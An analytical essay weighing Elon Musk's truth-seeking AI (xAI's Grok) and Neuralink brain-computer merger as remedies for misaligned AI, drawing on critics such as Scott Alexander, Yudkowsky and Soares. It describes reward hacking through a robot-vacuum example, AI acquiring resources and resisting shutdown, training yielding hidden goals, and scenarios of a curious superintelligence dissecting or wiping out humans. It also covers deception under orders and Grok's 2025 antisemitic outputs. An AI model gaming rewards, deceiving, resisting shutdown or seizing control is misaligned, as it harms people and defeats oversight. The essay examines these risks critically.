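# Truth-seeking AI and human-AI merger as Elon Musk's remedies for misaligned AI

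## The two proposals and the terms needed to judge them

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) quotes a 2014 speech in which he likened AI developers to a man who summons a demon, sure that he can control it. Musk has since proposed two remedies. One is an AI whose main goal is to find the truth, and which would preserve humanity because humanity is interesting. The other is an implant that connects the human brain to computers at high speed, so that people can keep pace with AI.

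Truth-seeking is the stated approach of xAI, the company Musk launched in 2023. xAI makes Grok, a family of AI models best known as a chatbot. Musk himself proposes merging humans with AI, which he pursues through Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

Before xAI existed, Musk planned a chatbot called TruthGPT, which he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to ...", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. At xAI's launch in 2023, he spoke of building "a good AGI" with the same purpose, as Fortune (2023) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hawley, in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries*, summed up the company's safety approach at the time as an AI that is "maximally curious" and truth-seeking.

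By 2026 truth-seeking was also a selling point. SpaceX bought xAI that February, and the glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders, ties Grok to "the development of truth-seeking artificial intelligence". The registration statement defines truth-seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence, logic, data and reasoning from first principles. The definition justifies this approach by SpaceX's mission to understand the universe and does not mention safety. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists a truth-seeking model among the company's core strengths, alongside its rocket launches and satellites.

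Musk also uses the word more loosely. He has accused rival companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt their models, and Built In quotes his promise of "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Many unpopular claims are false, so a model's readiness to make them is little evidence of whether it is trying to make its beliefs more accurate.

There is no sign that xAI has ever adopted merger as policy. xAI's *Our Mission* gives the company's mission as understanding the universe, and a later version of its site, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, describes tools that help researchers solve hard problems. The glossary in the SpaceX filing defines the AI business as computing capacity, Grok and the social network X. It has an entry for a planned electromagnetic launcher on the Moon but none for Neuralink or brain-computer interfaces. These omissions don't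 prove that xAI has no merger plan, and Musk is behind both xAI and Neuralink and could combine the two ideas at any time. Still, a company that sells shares to the public has strong reasons to describe a strategy it is pursuing, so on present evidence it would be a mistake to criticize xAI for the weaknesses of the merger plan.

### The companies and their names

Musk founded Neuralink, the older company, in 2016 with a group of scientists and engineers. His stated long-term reason was to increase bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second, because he thinks people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. Neuralink's first human trials enrolled people with paralysis, and this medical use does not depend on his argument about AI.

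xAI announced its formation on 12 July 2023. Musk was no newcomer to the industry. As Pastis recounts, he had sat on the original board of OpenAI, which he left in 2018, and had invested early in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. xAI finished training its first model, Grok-0, about five weeks after the announcement. That model had 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Grok-1 followed in November.

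xAI then acquired the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX accounts for both as deals between entities under common control, since Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes $250 billion of the combined value to xAI, citing people familiar with the matter. Neither deal included Neuralink.

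SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. It opened the offering on 4 June with 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The total comes to $75 billion, which matches the amount raised as reported in Mesazhi's *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re*, an Albanian news report. SpaceX expected Musk to keep about 82% of the votes after the listing, and two days later put the figure nearer 84% in its European prospectus. Outside shareholders therefore have no practical way to overrule him on what truth-seeking should mean in Grok.

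The AI unit has changed its name twice since the merger. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the deal (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) traces the change to an executive order of 29 September, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "superintelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The unit soon put the new name on its X account, website and privacy policy, according to Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand*. Later that month SpaceX opened a "SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network" for firms that build on Grok (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). SpaceXSI is the latest name on record, and the German market report *SpaceX-Aktie* also uses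 it in covering SpaceX's third-quarter results and the break-up of one of the unit's teams in November.

The new name is not evidence of what the unit's systems can do. Constantin explains that, until the government settles on a legal definition, SI covers the same technology that US law already defines as AI.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they did not test. A misaligned system pursues a different goal, often one that led to the same behavior as the intended goal during testing.

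AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its training reward without doing the task that the reward was supposed to measure. Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot vacuum cleaner to clean floors by rewarding it for every gram of dust it picks up. In the test room the dust bin stays locked, so picking up more dust means a cleaner floor. A customer then buys a robot with a loose bin. The robot, which keeps learning in use, finds that it can tip the dust out and collect it again, so its reward keeps rising while the floor stays dirty. It does this because the reward favours it, not because a part has broken.

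Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. The vacuum cleaner is misaligned, but its owner has full control of it because they can unplug it. The outcome Musk fears requires both a goal that conflicts with human interests and enough capability to keep pursuing that goal when people object.

Musk's remedies address different conditions. Truth-seeking is a choice of goal for the AI. If it worked, people might survive even after losing control of the AI, but the goal would have to be right because nobody could correct it afterwards. Merger leaves the AI's goal as it is and tries to make people capable enough to compete with it. A person can accept either plan and reject the other without contradiction.

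### How a language model gets its behaviour

Grok is a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build such a model in stages and could in principle pursue "truth-seeking" at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers show the model a vast body of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log₂ *p*, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of one eighth gives a penalty of three. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty. This rewards the model for accurately predicting what people write, including the false things they often write. Pretraining therefore gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular preference for true statements.

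In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or a program that checks a calculation or runs code. It has the same role as the dust counter. When the grader can verify answers, as in much of mathematics, the scores closely track correctness. But a persuasive mistake may score as high as a correct answer if the grader can measure only whether a rater liked it.

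Finally, the operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every conversation with the model. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. Telling a model to seek the truth may well change its answers, but that change is weak evidence about what goals, if any, its training produced, and even weaker evidence about how a far more capable successor would act.

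### Intelligence, goals and resources

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the argument over whether one would be dangerous depends on two claims that predate language models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its usual form in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end. A stronger chess program wins more often, but its goal is still to win at chess. Critics reply that a mind that understood enough would recognise moral truths and act on them. Defenders answer that an agent can know an act is wrong and remain unmoved, as some people do. The thesis concerns what is possible and does not predict which goals a given training method will produce.

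Musk's proposal is consistent with all of this. He selects one goal for the AI, curiosity, and tries to derive human survival from it. A looser version, in which an AI becomes good simply by learning enough truths, conflicts with the thesis and could work only if the critics are right about moral knowledge.

The other claim is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, and Bostrom later generalised the point as instrumental convergence. Energy and computing power help with nearly any task, and an agent can't complete its task if someone has switched it off. The same applies to an AI driven by curiosity, because bigger experiments take more matter and energy, and the AI can't learn without power.

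Other reasons can outweigh these. A system with a small task and a near deadline, for example, gains little from seizing a power station. But a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would have a large task and no deadline, so the argument applies to Musk's plan in particular. The plan's supporters need to show that the AI would find humans interesting enough to outweigh the other uses it could find for the land and energy they depend on.

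### Three separate questions

Truthfulness means saying only what is true. Honesty means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. A doctor who learned from an outdated textbook and repeats its errors in good faith is honest but, on those points, untruthful. Truth-seeking is about how an agent arrives at its beliefs, so a truth-seeking agent may still be dishonest or untruthful in what it tells people. A good poker player, for example, works hard to discover what cards the others hold but bluffs about their own.

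With these distinctions in place, Musk's truth-seeking proposal divides into three questions that public argument about Grok tends to run together.

If somebody built a powerful AI that really did aim at truth, would it spare humanity? No chatbot's record can settle this, because no chatbot has had the power to decide whether humanity survives. The answer has to come from argument and from formal models of curious agents.

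Building such an AI raises the engineering question of whether the training methods described above can give a system a lasting goal of that kind, and whether anyone could check that they had. Competition matters too, because a harmless AI offers little protection if a rival's dangerous one is stronger. xAI would therefore have to lead the field or persuade the leaders to copy its approach. According to a New York Times report summarised by *SpaceX-Aktie*, Musk has told employees that SpaceX is behind in AI development and that renting computing power to competitors earns more than using it for the company's own products.

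The public record of Grok's instructions, failures and measurements provides evidence on whether it has behaved like a truth-seeking AI. A poor record would count against xAI's execution and, to some extent, the feasibility of the plan, but it would leave open how an AI that did seek truth would behave. A good record would show that a company can make an accurate chatbot, but would fall far short of showing that a superintelligence would consider people worth keeping.

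## From 2014: why Musk proposed merging human brains with AI

Merger is the older of Musk's two remedies, and he turned to it after his warnings had failed. In 2014, the year of the "demon" speech, he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year, the blogger Tim Urban asked whether he would help build a superintelligent AI, and Musk answered that "we shouldn't build it". By 2017 he had decided that sounding the alarm was "clearly having no impact" and that he would have to help develop the technology in a good way. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Urban's 38,000-word article on Wait But Why, records both answers and Musk's long explanation of his reasoning.

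Musk had proposed the idea in public a year earlier, at the 2016 Code Conference in California. He said that even if AI turned out benign, people would be so far below it in intelligence that they would live like its house cats. His preferred solution, Digital Trends reported, was "an AI layer" on top of the existing layers of the brain. He called the device a neural lace, a term that Nautilus' *Will This "Neural Lace" Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2016) traces to the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. He didn't promise to build one, but Trusted Reviews quotes him as saying he probably should if nobody else did.

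In September 2016, Musk added a claim about safety in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview with Sam Altman (2016), who had founded OpenAI with him the year before. Musk said that if anyone who wanted the technology could have it, "we solve the control problem", because "we are the AI collectively" (as quoted by Inverse).

Over the eight years to August 2024, Musk became less sure of merger as a remedy, but his reasoning hardly changed. In February 2017 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", Fortune (2017) reported. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, an account of a 2018 television interview, he described Neuralink's long-term aim as a symbiosis that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. At Neuralink's public presentation in July 2019, he stressed that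 the implant would be optional and would let people keep up even with a benign AI. By August 2024 he was saying that merger "may help with AI safety" but was not a panacea, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

### The argument step by step

Musk has given the argument in pieces. Together his interviews yield this chain:

1. People have already extended their minds with machines. Phones and computers form a "digital tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system, the parts of the brain behind emotion and appetite, and the cortex, which plans and reasons.
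2. The link to that layer is very slow, above all in the direction from person to machine. Someone who writes on a phone is moving two thumbs.
3. An implant could make the link much faster. In 2024 Musk guessed that output could rise by three to six orders of magnitude, which means a thousand to a million times, and perhaps by more.
4. Over a fast enough link, an AI would stop feeling like a separate thing that the person consults. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban.
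5. The AI would then serve human wishes. The cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends much of its effort on satisfying it, and Musk thinks a digital layer could serve the brain in the same way.
6. If everyone who wanted such an AI could have one, billions of merged people would decide the future together, and no single AI or dictator could overpower them.

Musk's figures for the gap in speed have varied. In Dubai he gave ten bits per second for people and a trillion for computers. ITPro's *Elon Musk* describes the human figure as how fast people process information, but Teslarati's *Elon Musk says human brains need to merge with AI* ties it to typing, which fits his emphasis on output. In 2024 he put human communication below one bit per second, averaged over a day, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens. This counts each token as one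 bit, but a token usually carries several. Someone who produced 20,000 tokens a day at five bits each would average slightly more than one bit per second, which is still tiny compared with a trillion.

Musk's safety argument depends on his inferences that a fast link would make the AI part of the person, and that an AI that is part of a person would do what the person wants. How fast implants can become is a separate, engineering question.

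In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman reached a similar conclusion without relying on bandwidth. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He guessed that humans would otherwise serve as a biological bootloader for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do.

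Altman's idea of merging is much looser than Musk's. Electrodes in the brain would count, but so would becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that such a friendship isn't a true merger. Altman also didn't explain how a merge would make the AI care about people. Sharing hardware doesn't supply the common aims that hold a team together.

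The idea still has supporters. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep their grasp on the world. In January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company, according to dataojitori's *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post. In public, Altman now describes OpenAI's aims more mildly. The Nation (2026) quotes a post from May in which he promised tools to "augment and elevate people".

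### Whether a faster channel would solve the control problem

Musk uses "control problem" for two dangers. A small group might monopolise a powerful AI, or the AI might go rogue and escape anyone's control.

Wide access to AI is a sensible remedy for monopoly. Musk told Wait But Why that one Superman with a terrible character would be much less of a threat if everyone came from Superman's home planet. But the remedy requires very many people to have the technology, and brain surgery is a slow way to distribute it. In 2024 Musk agreed that hundreds of millions of people could have Neuralink implants within a couple of decades. Most of the world's eight billion people would still have none, and the early owners would hold the kind of advantage he fears.

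Brain implants might start as luxuries and become common, as mobile phones did, but giving everyone an implant would not give everyone control over the AI. Urban describes the AI layer as a system in the cloud, so whoever ran it could change it or withdraw it for every user at once.

More bandwidth would help less against a rogue AI. Musk told Urban that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on people. But a faster connection only carries more instructions, and an AI follows them only if its training has given it the goal of doing so. Even if its owner could send it a million bits of instructions per second, the misaligned robot vacuum cleaner would keep tipping out its dust.

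Musk made a better argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that someone may want to make a plant happy, but the plant isn't saying a lot. Likewise, an AI with the goal of helping people could serve them better if it had detailed information about what they wanted. This could prevent some alignment failures, those caused by instructions that leave too much out, but only if the AI had the right goal to begin with.

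One could go further and train the AI on brain signals, so that it learned to pursue whatever its user approved of. The channel would then help shape the AI's goals. But approval would also become the reward, which creates a risk of reward hacking. Musk describes Neuralink as a device that both reads and generates electrical signals in the brain. For an AI with that kind of access, producing the feeling of approval might be easier than doing what the user would approve of. Urban raised a related worry that hackers might change a person's thoughts or vote without the person knowing.

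Musk's comparison with the limbic system doesn't show that a merged AI would serve its user. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and both die when it dies. An AI in a data centre doesn't depend on its user's survival in this way. The digital layer that people already have doesn't reliably serve them either. Altman admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do. In 2024, Musk said only that "in a benign scenario" the AI might be trying to make the human limbic system happy. To work as a safety plan, merger has to help bring that scenario about.

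### The human as the slow part

Urban also told Musk that, even with an implant, a person would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk replied that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct". By his own numbers, a person sending ten bits per second needs more than 3,000 years to send what a machine sends in one second at a trillion bits per second. With a millionfold improvement, it would still take the person about 28 hours.

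Sending more bits also does not necessarily mean making more decisions. Musk told Fridman that the brain works hard to compress a thought into a few words, and that this may be helpful because it forces people to pick out what matters most. He expects people with a faster link to become "far more verbose", much as software became bloated once computers had memory to spare.

Two years before the Code Conference, Bostrom had made a related argument in *Superintelligence* that brain implants were not a likely route to superintelligence. He pointed out that the eye already takes in nearly ten million bits per second, and that more data would do little good unless the brain regions that interpret it, which make up almost the whole brain, improved too. Anyone able to build such an upgrade would in effect have built an artificial general intelligence, which could work just as well outside the skull,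 without surgery.

Bostrom's point about the eye doesn't address Musk's main complaint, which is about output. His point about the rest of the brain applies to output as well, because an implant can't transmit a judgement that the brain hasn't yet formed. Bostrom wasn't asking whether implants would make AI safer, though.

Musk's best reply is that people may not need to keep up. In 2024 he suggested that humans could be the AI's "source of will", and the owner of a company can direct thousands of employees without following every task. But an owner can state a goal in a sentence, so this arrangement depends on trustworthy employees and hardly needs an implant. If people have to check the AI's work, they would be far behind even at a million times today's speed. A rival AI that never waited for a human would then also have the advantage over a merged one.

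### The usefulness problem

Musk's other promise in Dubai concerned what purpose people would have once machines did most things better. Teslarati connects it with mass unemployment and with his view that people must augment themselves to add value to the economy. He also raised the question of meaning, which he considered a much harder problem. Futurism's *Here’s What Elon Musk Thinks About Brain Implants, AI, And Basic Income* quotes him asking, "Do you feel useless?"

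A faster channel would make people more productive as long as they had something to add. Urban imagines designers sending a picture of a building straight from their minds to a screen, where colleagues adjust it by thought. But once an AI could do the whole job alone, an employer who hired a merged worker would be paying for the same AI plus a slower human. People could still earn a living if they owned the AI or customers wanted a human involved, but neither requires an implant.

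Merger might better preserve a sense of purpose. Urban suggests that when the AI layer solved a problem, its user would say "I got it" rather than "My AI got it". The user could feel this way even if the AI had done all the work, so whether merger solves the problem of purpose depends on whether people want to be useful or would be satisfied with feeling useful.

### Whether the implants would arrive in time

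A merger can protect people only if it happens before they lose control of AI. Musk saw this in 2017, when he told Urban that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. His forecasts at the time left barely enough time for this. He thought that people without disabilities could be using implants in eight to ten years. According to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018), he expected AI to resemble a visit from super-intelligent aliens in 10 or 20 years at most. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said of the implant forecast that "it's not going to happen". The writer Ramez Naam told Urban that it might be 50 years before people began to get implants for non-medical reasons.

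In Musk's later forecasts, AI surpasses human intelligence before the merger he proposed as a remedy is possible. In 2024 he said the "futuristic cyborg" was 10 or 15 years away, so 2034 at the earliest. In July 2026 he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, around 2031, and humans to have lost control in ten, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with The Economist.

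AI may speed up research on implants, as Musk could reply, but it would also speed up research on AI. Musk is trying to advance both. In the same 2024 interview, he said that xAI would not win unless it increased its computing power for training faster than everyone else.

### Whether the person survives the merger

Even if the implants arrived in time and the AI did as its users wished, those users might no longer be the people who had agreed to the surgery. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) challenges the idea that people must enhance their brains to escape hostile AI and unemployment. She imagines someone who adds a memory chip, years later a chip that connects to the internet, and then one enhancement after another, and she asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

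Her argument depends on what philosophers call essential properties, the features a person can't lose without ceasing to exist. Hair colour isn't essential, but some part of a person's psychology may be. In her essay *Should You Merge With A.I.?* she compares knowingly giving up an essential property to suicide, and adds that philosophers have no clear answer about which properties are essential. In Nautilus, she warned that people who enhance themselves might therefore end their lives without knowing it. If so, merging with AI could prevent an AI takeover but still end the lives of the people who merged.

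Musk's view of identity makes this less worrying. "What are we but our memories?" he asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He thought that if a machine painlessly took someone apart and reassembled them a moment later with no loss of information, the destruction of the first body would be irrelevant. On this view, an implant does no harm as long as the memories remain.

The usual objection is that the machine could make two copies. Both would have all the memories, but they would be two people, and the original can't be identical to both. Defenders can answer that memory is enough when there is only one successor, and that people already survive enormous changes between childhood and old age.

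A person may well survive gradual change, but under Musk's plan the merged being would have to leave most of its thinking to the AI to compete with a superintelligence. The more it did so, the weaker the grounds would be for calling it the same person.

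## 2023: the claim that a curious AI would keep humans because they are interesting

Musk's other remedy leaves people as they are and relies on the AI's own goal to protect them. He named the idea on 17 February 2023, writing on Twitter, "What we need is TruthGPT". In April he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* quotes both statements. ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT* reports that he also compared such an AI to humans, who try to protect chimpanzees. In the same interview, he complained that ChatGPT had a liberal bias, which he planned to counter with his own AI (Fortune, 2023).

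Musk developed the idea in two live audio discussions on Twitter in the week he launched xAI. The first, on 12 July, was an hour-long conversation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher (NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*). Musk said that xAI would try to make a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into it. He called this "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint", and expected such an AI to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity". Reuters' *Elon Musk launches AI firm xAI* (2023) reports that he predicted superintelligence in five or six years.

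On 14 July he spoke again, with xAI's founding engineers, in a talk that *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) describes as "often meandering". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

### The argument and the premises it leaves out

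Put in order, Musk's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A maximally curious AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. An agent that wants this will preserve what it finds interesting.
3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
4. So a maximally curious AI will preserve humanity.

The third premise is easy to grant. Musk supported it in the second talk by pointing out that nobody has found evidence of aliens, so consciousness may be extremely rare. A scientist with the only known specimen of something would think hard before destroying it.

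But the comparison with Mars shows at most that humans are more interesting than nothing, and a superintelligence would have other options. An AI that always chose the most interesting option would keep people only if it found them at least as interesting as anything else it could do with the matter and energy they depend on. That is a far stronger claim, and it would have to stay true indefinitely, however much the AI learned about people. Even then, it would show only that the AI would keep humans, not that they would live well.

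The blogger Scott Alexander attacked all of these hidden premises three days after the second talk, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his site Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he felt deep affection for the plan, but it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He summarized the second objection by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...".

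His longer version begins with what a curious AI might prefer to keeping humans. It might find sentient lizard-people more interesting, at least after studying humans for a thousand years. It might also learn more by dissecting a few thousand people, working out the basic principles and running simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might settle for something like the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more to them than preferences about traffic. It also might not share human taste. If the most complex thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and lose interest in the rest. On LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, one commenter thought the AI might prefer to cover the Earth with other AIs and study the society they formed.

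Alexander gave the example of lab rats to show how interest can run out. Scientists have sometimes made rats extremely happy to see what would happen, he wrote, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Musk could reply that people, unlike rats, keep inventing things, so a living civilisation would keep producing surprises that no recording of it would contain. This is a fair point against the dissect-and-simulate scenario, and it probably means humans would stay interesting for longer. How much longer depends on how well the AI could predict them, and Musk's plan is for an AI far more intelligent than they are.

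The AI might find human suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. This reminded Shin of Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever. That computer also keeps humans, and Musk's stated argument includes no reason why a curious AI would treat them better.

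Alexander predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise the originals, run its simulations and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He admitted that he was being overdramatic, and nobody should treat this as a forecast. But his objection holds as long as a curious AI could do any of these things without becoming less curious, because Musk is claiming that curiosity would protect people.

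### Whether keeping humans would be cheap

The best defence of the interest argument is that an AI could have both humans and other interesting things, so humans don't have to be more interesting than every alternative. When someone on LessWrong objected that humanity was surely not the most interesting thing one could assemble from the same atoms, another commenter replied that atoms were not scarce. All of Jupiter was available nearby, and the AI would run out of creative ideas before it ran out of matter.

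The same commenter objected that an AI might find billions of humans boring and decide that a few million was closer to the optimal number. Almost everyone alive would then die, even though humanity would survive, as Musk promised.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, reject the defence altogether. They criticise Musk's plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and again in an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would kill people, because keeping humans healthy and free is a wasteful way to discover truths. This argument is most persuasive if humans are a means of producing truths, since a superintelligence would do research better than they could. Musk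 treats humans as something to study, but an AI that wanted to learn about them would still have little reason to leave them free and healthy, since experimenters usually learn more by interfering.

An AI would not necessarily exterminate humans just because keeping them was inefficient. In Transformer's *Book Review*, the reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around, even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. A reader replied beneath the review that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect. People valued timber and farmland more than monkeys.

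Musk's comparison with chimpanzees supports making AI sympathetic at least as well as it supports making it curious. Humans are the most curious species known, but their curiosity about nature hasn't stopped them from wiping out other species, as Dazed (2023) pointed out when xAI launched. People have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity. Where people do protect chimpanzees, they act largely out of sympathy, backed by law.

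### Why Musk preferred curiosity to programmed morality

Musk offered curiosity as an alternative to giving AI a moral code. On 12 July he said that anyone who programs a morality into an AI has to choose which one, and asked, "who's making these decisions?" (ACS, 2023).

Alexander shared the worry. He wrote that an AI with exactly the values of San Francisco's professional class in 2023 would be bad for anyone who disliked those values, and might also prevent moral progress for everyone else. People once accepted slavery and later saw that it conflicted with their other principles, and an AI that fixed today's values in place could prevent similar changes. But by making an AI curious, Musk would still be choosing its goal, though indirectly and irreversibly. When asked on 14 July whether the public would have a say in xAI, Musk said that any verified human who wanted a vote on the company's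 future should get one, perhaps for a ten-dollar fee. Three years later, the SpaceX listing left him with more than four-fifths of the votes.

His other reason was the "Waluigi" problem, named after the opposite of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's Super Mario games. The theory is that a model trained to have some quality must learn what that quality is, and that a small disturbance could then flip it into pursuing the opposite. In Musk's words, "if you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi". He thought OpenAI risked this by teaching its models that some things are good and others bad. He argued on 14 July that an AI devoted to truth would be safe, since physics is simply true and has no opposite to flip into.

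This confuses facts with goals. Nobody can invert the law of gravity, but someone can invert the goal of learning about gravity, for example by trying to hide or distort what is known. An accurate picture of the world also helps an agent with bad aims.

Alexander doubted that the Waluigi effect was real. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to oppose Nazism, so he suggested asking it to say good things about a series of historical figures and then about Hitler. In his experience it refused, and he had never seen it switch to praising Hitler. Most examples of Waluigis were thought experiments or contrived prompts that indirectly told the model to misbehave. His informal test of one chatbot can show that the effect wasn't common in ordinary use, but not that it never happens.

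He added that if the theory were true, it would also apply to curiosity. Training a maximally curious AI would risk producing a maximally incurious one, which might sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to cities. This second reply is stronger because it works whether or not Waluigis exist. If they don't, Musk loses one of his two reasons for avoiding a moral code.

Musk also worried about teaching AI to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the crew to a monolith without telling them about it. In his reading, HAL concludes that it should kill them and deliver the bodies. A film isn't evidence about real machines, but it is reasonable to worry about an AI under orders to deceive its users. The remedy, though, is honesty, and a curious AI might still lie to people to see how they react.

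### Whether training could make an AI curious

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of curiosity, even if that goal were a good one. Around 2010, he wrote, people working on alignment debated which long-term goal to choose and hoped a programmer could then write it into a file. By 2023 developers were steering AI with reinforcement learning. Many goals could fit the behaviour they rewarded, and they couldn't see which one the AI had acquired. In the locked test room, for example, the robot vacuum cleaner would behave the same way whether its goal was "clean the floor" or "pick up dust".

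Alexander imagined an AI that Musk rewards whenever it acts curious. The AI discovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity that xAI can devise. Alexander listed several goals that would explain this behavior and what each might lead to once the AI was powerful.

| What the AI may actually want | What it might do with enough power |
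|---|---|
| To know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on those that interest humans | Destroy the solar system, since it can be certain of every fact about an empty one |
| To learn about things that already exist | Forbid people to have children, who would only complicate the picture |
| To observe complexity, as information theory defines it | Replace humans with random noise, which is more complex |

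He called the last case exaggerated, but suspected that something boring would perfectly satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity. The first case also shows a tension in Musk's own wording. On 14 July he described truth-seeking as reducing the error between what one thinks is true and what is true, which an AI could do by making the world simpler as well as by learning more. The interest argument requires an AI that wants to find new things out, not just one with few false beliefs.

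Alexander granted that this difficulty was no worse for xAI than for other companies, but he thought Musk's choice of goal would make it harder to solve in practice. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office today, so its developers can find and fix faults in each model before they build a stronger one. He couldn't see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. xAI has since sold Grok to ordinary users and businesses as an assistant, so it gets the practice Alexander described, but mostly in making a model follow instructions.

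He also noted that many researchers hope to build an AI slightly smarter than people and ask it to solve alignment, but a curious AI might find insects more interesting than alignment. Almost getting curiosity right could also be unusually bad, because an AI with something close to human curiosity, but not quite the good kind, might want to vivisect people.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. According to Transformer, their book gives "We'll make them care about truth, and then we'll be okay" as an example of how engineers don't talk when they respect a problem. In the supplement, they compare AI training to human evolution. Our ancestors may have seemed to care about eating healthy meals, but they were driven by tastes that stopped leading to healthy meals once somebody invented Oreos. Similarly, an AI might seek the truth throughout training and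 then pursue something else when it had new options.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Grok has already proved them right, citing the 2025 episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because they themselves argue that how a company trains an early AI to talk has little bearing on the goals it will have as a superintelligence. If so, the episode is weak evidence about the goals of Grok's successors. It does show that xAI couldn't reliably control a much simpler system, which is a good reason to doubt that it could give a superintelligence one precise goal.

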